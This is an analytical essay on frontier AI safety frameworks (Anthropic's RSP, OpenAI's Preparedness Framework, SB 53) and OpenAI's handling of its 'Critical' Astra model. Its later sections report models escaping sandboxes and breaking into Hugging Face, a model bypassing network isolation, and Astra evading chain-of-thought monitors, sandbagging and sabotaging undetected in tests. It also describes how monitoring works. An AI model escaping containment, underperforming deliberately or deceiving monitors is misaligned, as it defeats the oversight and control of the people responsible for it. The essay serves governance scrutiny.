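- Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to fail to get sufficiently useful help from a version of the model without its safety training.
- The company had to forecast whether more training or better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company expected this to happen, and warned in a footnote of a possibly long period in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

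The threshold for Claude Opus 4 was a forerunner of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The policy then required a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. The same burden of proof applied at that level, and this time Anthropic had to conclude that the model was far enough below the ASL-4 threshold.

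OpenAI had more discretion. By its own later account, it had described in June 2025 how it was preparing for the High threshold in biology, with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from external experts. When it released ChatGPT agent the next month, it applied the High label as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is roughly the High threshold. Its framework did not require this precaution, and the SAG could have asked for a deep dive instead if it wanted stronger proof.

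In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it blamed the immature science of testing. Besides running quick tests of biological knowledge, it had supported an extensive trial in a biological laboratory, which is a more realistic test than a written exam. The trial's results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, developers have more powerful models than the one it tested.

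If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the outcome depends largely on the standard of proof. A precautionary standard is easier to accept when the safeguards are affordable, and Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It doubted that the cost would stay reasonable at higher levels, where a company might be unable to achieve some of the security measures alone. If a company had to adopt such measures whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have a strong incentive to conclude that it could.

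### Companies as judges of their own models

This incentive is the most serious objection to letting companies assess themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic used the same argument to justify rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old version, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Anthropic responded by reducing what a crossing would require. Its assessments may now be more candid, partly because less depends on them, but the same executives still decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

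Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Until it brings in outside reviewers more widely, they write, it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them to show demand.

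Another defence is that the developer has the best evidence. It can test a model during training and without the safety training that would hide dangerous abilities. It also knows things about its own work that no benchmark measures. Google DeepMind, for example, may judge whether a model has reached its thresholds for AI research partly from how much its research has sped up. An outside evaluator with a few weeks of access to a finished model would be at a disadvantage.

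But this is a much stronger reason for the company to gather the evidence than to judge it. A reviewer who received the unredacted report and could question the people who wrote it would have most of the same information. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. It writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

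The decisions of 2025 count somewhat in the companies' favour. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the higher level, though they could have cited the lack of proof as a reason not to. However, the safeguards required at that level were manageable, so these decisions are weak evidence of what a company would do if the same doubt meant stopping work on its most valuable model.

Employees are a partial check, since some of them see information that outsiders cannot, and they can object to a determination but not change it. Anthropic promises to show its final, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to accept anonymous complaints that it has broken the policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, although the company may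 withhold highly sensitive details.

Outside evaluators have had narrower access, usually on the company's terms. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Such tests are better at showing that a company has underestimated its model than at confirming that a model is harmless. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a well-defended system, the company can hardly deny that the model has that ability, but a failed attempt may be due to the evaluator's lack of time or skill.

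Anthropic's reasoning had received little formal outside review by February 2026. The company said then that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots. Each year a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the main steps of its procedure, but this review excludes what Anthropic calls "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had received and approved a Risk Report without assessing whether they had judged the model correctly.

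## What a crossing requires, and how a company can avoid it

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the consequence clause in its framework sets out the company's obligations. How demanding the clause is depends on its verb, the standard the company has to meet, the deadline for meeting it, and who may waive it.

### Reading a consequence clause

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development if a model reaches the Critical level. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, and under this clause alone it could resume development once it had described adequate safeguards, even if it had not built them. Another passage is stricter, since it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or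 not OpenAI plans to release the model. In effect, OpenAI may keep developing a Critical model after the halt as long as it judges the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI had no standard for the Critical level when it published this version of the framework in April 2025. The appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It rated Astra Critical under the old version, before making that update. OpenAI's *Safety* news page showed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

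High models must also meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard. To apply it, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well the safeguards work, and the level of effectiveness the safeguards must reach. To keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, for example, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, monitor its users, and give access only to people it trusts. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could then measure how much effort it takes to make the model comply. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether the result is good enough.

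The framework does not specify how much risk may remain. If people made 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, safeguards that stopped 90 percent would let 1,000 through, and those that stopped 99 percent would let 100 through. OpenAI could call either result sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing this version, promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the standard, although OpenAI now describes the procedure in more detail.

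The timing of a safeguard can matter as much as its strength. A safeguard required only before release does not protect against someone stealing the model earlier, or against the model acting on its own inside the company. For High cyber capability, OpenAI therefore requires security controls during development, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. The safeguards it lists for High biological capability cover only security and misuse by outsiders.

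Other companies set the standard differently. Meta's February 2025 framework committed Meta to stopping development of a model at the critical risk level and not releasing one at the high level. But a risk counted as critical only if Meta could not mitigate it in the planned deployment. xAI's August 2025 framework accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A numerical limit is easier to check than a word like "sufficiently", though the result depends on which queries xAI puts in the test.

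The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clauses differ on all four points. The Anthropic entries are based on Williams and Freund's description of version 3.0 of the company's policy.

| Threshold | Required action | Standard | Deadline | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology or cybersecurity | Put safeguards and security controls in place | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Security during development, misuse safeguards before release | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse |
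| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Put security controls in place | OpenAI's "High standard" for security | During development | As above |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt, then put safeguards in place | A Critical standard that the 2025 text leaves open | During development | As above |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Maintain protections | At least ASL-3 | Already in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
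| Anthropic, sabotage | Describe the models' capabilities and how it monitors them | Disclosure | In periodic reports | As above |
| Anthropic, automated research | Pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap | Goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments | Target dates set by Anthropic | As above |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Draw up a response plan | Remaining risk acceptable | Starts at an alert threshold just below the level | "The appropriate governance function" |

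Crossing a more alarming threshold does not always have stronger consequences. Automated research is arguably the most far-reaching ability in the table, yet at Anthropic it mainly triggers goals the company can revise.

### How "High" changed its meaning

The same word can also have different consequences in two versions of one framework. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred it from releasing a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards in place. Since April 2025, "High" has described what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses, regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI may release a High model once it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

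Suppose a model can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably hardened companies. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have scored it high, added safeguards and scored it again. OpenAI could release it if the second score was medium. Under the 2025 rules, the model remains High however good the safeguards are, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. Both versions allow release if the safeguards work very well. If they work only fairly well, the 2023 rules would have ruled out release if the second score was still high, while the 2025 rules leave the SAG and the chief executive to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

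OpenAI had a good reason to stop repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it called "flawed". A model trained to refuse will do badly on those tests, but someone who gets around the refusals can still use its full capabilities. Assessing each safeguard separately measures that danger better. However, the change also removed a simple rule that outsiders could check against a published score.

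When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in biology. Under the rules in force at the time, this meant that the release needed strong safeguards. A reader going by the 2023 rules might have thought the company was breaking its promise.

Similarly, OpenAI can now continue developing a model under safeguards even if the model's capability remains "Critical."

### Exit clauses

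OpenAI's chief executive can release a model even if the SAG finds its safeguards insufficient, unless the board reverses the decision. This power works as an exit clause, even though it doesn't look like an exception. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not specifically promise to publish whether the SAG agreed.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause concerns competitors. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. The idea is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. OpenAI may then lower its requirements for that capability, but only if it meets three conditions:

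- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders, since OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the clause in secret. The first is weaker than it looks, because "meaningfully" is undefined and each company would judge its own contribution. If ten developers used a clause like this in turn, and each raised the overall risk by 2 percent, each could call its own increase negligible, though together they would raise the risk by about 22 percent (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The third condition would not prevent this, because it only requires OpenAI to do better than the developer that prompted the change, however careless that developer is.

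OpenAI may also be able to take competitors into account without using the clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other evidence. A careless rival could therefore influence what counts as sufficient in ordinary decisions, for which the framework does not repeat the clause's three conditions.

The broadest way for a company to avoid its obligations is to amend the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's leadership decides on them, so the people the framework is supposed to restrain can rewrite it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, it also ended the ban on releasing a model still rated high for persuasion after mitigations. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlighted the change in its headline. OpenAI argued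 that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It kept separate rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

Amendments can make a framework stricter or correct a mistake. But whatever the reason, outsiders can count on the old promise only until the next version takes effect, unless a law attaches consequences to the change.

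### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic removed its best-known promise by amending its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, omits this language.

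Williams and Freund explain that the earlier promise already had an exit clause. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to follow soon. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic said that if it did this, it would also press the US government to act. For the 16 months before Anthropic removed the promise to pause, it had therefore depended on what competitors did.

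Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include maintaining ASL-3 protections and making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if these are more effective and cost about the same. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and include that every developer should, at certain thresholds, give a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Developers should also protect their models' weights against theft by states, a standard Anthropic previously set for itself at a higher capability level. Anthropic now says only that it will "strive to advance" these recommendations.

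Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic used to have to decide to weaken its protection, and now it can keep the weaker safeguards without making a new decision.

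To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. In one, the Risk Report, it describes the overall level of risk, any gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic could conclude in a report that the risk was unacceptably high and still defend a release.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how this works for misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic knowing. If it did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on Anthropic's ability to contain it. The policy sets no figure for how likely the safeguards must be to prevent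 a catastrophe before Anthropic may proceed.

The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. This goal is easier to check than "sufficiently minimize" because it includes a comparison and a date, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

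Four more versions followed, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The August Risk Report lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and to the rules on redactions and reviews, but no new promise to pause. Version 3.4 has the same main sections as version 3.0.

In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. Readers can learn little from this until the company says which part, because the obligations differ. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons call for protections that Anthropic already has, while the threshold for automated research calls for work on its goals and, in some cases, an outside review.

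### Promises that depend on competitors

Holden Karnofsky, who explained if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expects the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He also grants that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

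The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both accounts may be right. The text allowed the change, but Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic mainly argues that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused while the others continued, the risk could increase, because less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

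Whether a pause by Anthropic would raise or lower the overall risk depends on how much risk Anthropic would create by going ahead and how much rivals would add if it fell behind. Suppose that releasing an inadequately protected model would add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while a pause would add 1 point by helping less careful rivals. Pausing would then lower the risk by 2 points, but if the figures were reversed, it would raise the risk by 2 points. Nobody can measure either quantity well, and the company making the estimate would lose money by pausing. The promise to pause applied only when a model was dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate, which is when going ahead is likely to be riskiest.

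Anthropic has a stronger case when a safeguard is too difficult for one company. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic says the report describes RAND's highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. A company that promised to meet this standard alone would in effect be committing to stop.

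Even achievable safeguards can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A company with that overhead on all its work would get about five-sixths as much done on the same hardware as a rival that did no monitoring.

Critics answer that a promise a company drops under competition is of little use to anyone else. In a companion post, also called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi summarises the change as dropping the promise to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

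A simple calculation supports the critics. If five rivals have models at a threshold, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all five have them is about 33 percent (0.8^5). A promise that lapses when any one rival falls short would lapse about two times in three. More rivals would make a lapse more likely, and outsiders have the most reason to want the promise when the race is crowded.

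A conditional promise can still be worth something if outsiders can check the condition. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause at least requires it to admit that it has lowered its safeguards and to share information about how they compare. Under version 3, Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether its lead is large enough to do more. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its own unilateral commitments.

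Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused. It could have kept the promise and later used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which is the option they prefer.

Anthropic could have kept the pause and narrowed the exit clause, for example by letting an outside reviewer decide whether a rival's conduct had triggered it. It could also have made promises that were easier to keep and did not depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

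Anthropic's account of its own influence also weakens its argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like pressure leads others to adopt it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. If promises spread in this way, rivals' failure so far to match one is a weak reason to drop it.

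The practices that have spread so far, such as published frameworks and filters that block help with biological weapons, are a small burden compared with a long pause. It is much less clear that rivals would copy a pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) also objects that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier encourage other companies to race.

Companies have sometimes held back without a firm promise to do so. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, including a delay to the company's Mythos model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said this delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.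 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

These decisions suggest that leading companies can pause for some weeks on their own, but they do not show that a company would accept an indefinite pause, which the old promise could have required. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Version 3 largely leaves that choice to the company.

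Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back, which is why OpenAI proposed them in November. However, InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Without enforcement, each company would have to judge whether its rivals were complying, and any sign that one was not would give the others a reason to stop too.

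## OpenAI's first "Critical" model, August to November 2026

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI published enough about the following weeks to reconstruct most of the sequence of events, but not to determine whether it kept the promise.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks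 and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, some Astra training and evaluation met the requirements, but many other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run. RL is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

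In the same post, OpenAI announced it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the framework was outdated. OpenAI's wording was milder, though it did say it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical and wrote in the same post that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

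OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was mostly a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol 59 percent. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest. OpenAI also simulated a test environment in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report on the model, that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

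Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade these monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These conditions were artificial, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

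If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI's argument for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI responds in the overview that alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, is the "primary lever" and monitoring is an additional layer. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on alignment tests, which OpenAI itself warns have limits.

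### Effects of the label and of the Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was responding to the break-in and the Astra results in the same weeks, so it is easy to attribute too much of what OpenAI did to the "Critical" label.

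The two-week training pause is the main example. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause followed the break-in. She also writes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. A reader could easily conclude that the Critical label caused the pause.

OpenAI's explanations differ somewhat. In August it gave three reasons for slowing down: the break-in, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its research. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training infrastructure.

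Neither post says when the pause began. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July. If the pause began within a few days of that, it was over or nearly over when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. The break-in is therefore the more likely cause of the pause, although early results from Astra may have added urgency.

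The table separates the measures by what they covered and by their most likely cause.

| Measure | What it covered | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop to model runs that could execute code or use internet-capable tools | Frontier models in OpenAI's research clusters | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in RL training | Latest models intended for release | Mainly the break-in |
| Hold on the largest RL run until 28 August | Future versions of Astra | Both |
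| Wider monitoring of RL training and evaluations with tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra | Label |
| Strictest security rules, with a pause for work that did not meet them | Astra, cyber models and other cyber-related work | Label |

The label's clearest effect was a set of security and monitoring rules. Before 7 August, the new monitoring requirement covered Astra's RL training and evaluations. From then on, it covered all use of Astra with tools, which would include an employee using it to write and run code.

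The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

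Forlini pointed to research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Forlini also wrote that the new measures were difficult to judge because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in.

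OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20 percent monitoring overhead applies only to the inference compute being monitored, meaning compute used to run a model rather than adjust its weights. If inference took up 60 percent of the compute in a training run, monitoring all of that inference would add about 12 percent to the run's total. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work, but gives no figure.

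### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November account

The new safeguards soon failed in one case. On 20 September, a research model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

This happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large RL run. In August the company said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload alone could not gain unauthorized internet access. The failure is evidence against OpenAI's confidence in those controls, but it doesn't show that the other safeguards were inadequate. The September pause had little to do with the "Critical" label. It fits better with a general promise in the Preparedness Framework to review safeguards when there is reasonable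 evidence that they are not working as expected.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. KTVU adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

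OpenAI therefore held this model back because of its behaviour, not simply because of its capabilities. The company had already released one Critical model, and in November it released two more, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The public cannot tell from a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity whether OpenAI will release a model, because that depends on the company's judgement of the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

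On 18 November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. ITHome reports that OpenAI's training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and that the company can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This new control shortens only the time between the order and the stop. Under the time limits announced in August, staff could have up to an hour after the system detected a problem before they had to give the order.

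OpenAI also said in November it was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, in the form of safety cases, the structured arguments it had proposed in September. A safety case is closer than a list of security measures to what a Critical standard would need, because it has to explain why the measures are enough.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks for the new models "are not nothing", but doubts that they would be enough "if it mattered most". GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests, and thezvi expects such monitoring to become nearly worthless in the cases where it matters. OpenAI's results support the worry that models are getting better at evading monitoring, but they don't yet show that the monitoring has failed. thezvi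 accepts that for now it could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

The argument that OpenAI complied starts from the framework's wording, which required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" suitable safeguards. OpenAI listed its stricter controls on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the Astra work that fell short of them and restarted the large RL run only after putting the new requirements in place. It did all this before formally designating the model. The framework also does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, so the lack of a published standard is not in itself a breach. Axios describes the obligation in similar terms, as slowing down development until the right safeguards are in place.

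But if the list of 7 August was enough, the halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. This would be fine if OpenAI had prepared a demanding standard in advance, as if-then commitments are supposed to encourage. However, a list of measures such as "isolated testing environments" is not a standard, because it does not specify how strong the isolation has to be.

The argument that OpenAI did not comply is that some Astra work continued. On 18 August OpenAI said that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, so some of the training may have happened before it finished defining them. "Halt further development" is also an odd way to describe continuing to train the model under stricter rules.

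A small difference in wording supports this view. The framework requires OpenAI to specify "safeguards and security controls" for biology and self-improvement, but "safeguards and security controls standards" for cybersecurity. The extra word may be an editing mistake, but read literally, it means OpenAI had to write standards rather than just choose measures.

OpenAI's posts on Astra came closest to such a standard on 1 September, four days after the large run restarted. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These requirements state what the safeguards are for but don't set the level of performance needed to pass.

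The new measures are also hard to distinguish from what OpenAI already required at the High level. The 2025 framework's list for High models includes workload isolation, network controls, encryption, strict limits on access and continuous monitoring. OpenAI strengthened most of these in August. A Critical standard presumably has to be stricter than the High one, but outsiders cannot tell how much stricter, or whether the August measures were strict enough.

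OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to answer such questions in advance in a framework update, which it did not finish in time for Astra. The delay broke no commitment, but it meant that OpenAI had to set the requirements for Astra while it was already developing the model.

It also matters when the obligation began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI already had safeguards it considered sufficient, and there was nothing left to halt. But then a company could postpone the obligation by taking longer to decide on the designation. The framework partly addresses this by requiring additional safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not clearly require a halt for them.

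OpenAI probably met a narrow reading of the clause by 28 August, when it said the new requirements were in place. Its compliance during the previous three weeks is more doubtful. If the promise to halt already applied on 7 August, OpenAI kept it only if the controls it listed that day met a Critical standard, and nothing in its August posts shows that they did.

The Safeguards Report for Astra's development and the Safety Advisory Group's record of its decision could together settle whether OpenAI complied. The report should state how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. If dated, these documents would show what the company treated as a Critical standard and when the group accepted it. A log of the Astra work done between 6 August and that date would show whether any of it came too early. For example, if the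 group accepted the standard on 7 August, OpenAI has a good case that it complied, but if the group accepted it on 27 August, Astra's training continued for about three weeks without an accepted standard.

OpenAI does not have to publish these papers in full, and it may redact or summarize what it publishes about major releases. In the system card's account of internal use, OpenAI says it paused workloads until they complied with the new safeguards, but does not say when each one stopped or resumed.

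## Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state's Attorney General can sue those that don't, and a lawsuit could force a company to hand over records. The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company, so a threshold term such as "High" can create a legal duty in California that the company itself defined.

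### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers. Under the text in AGORA, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its new models, but it would not need a framework, and the law's penalty clause would not apply to it.

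A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, which include:

- how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies mitigations based on those assessments
- how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
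- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company only has to follow the procedure it describes, whether strict or lax. Exit clauses also apply, so if a framework lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains, doing so complies with the framework.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

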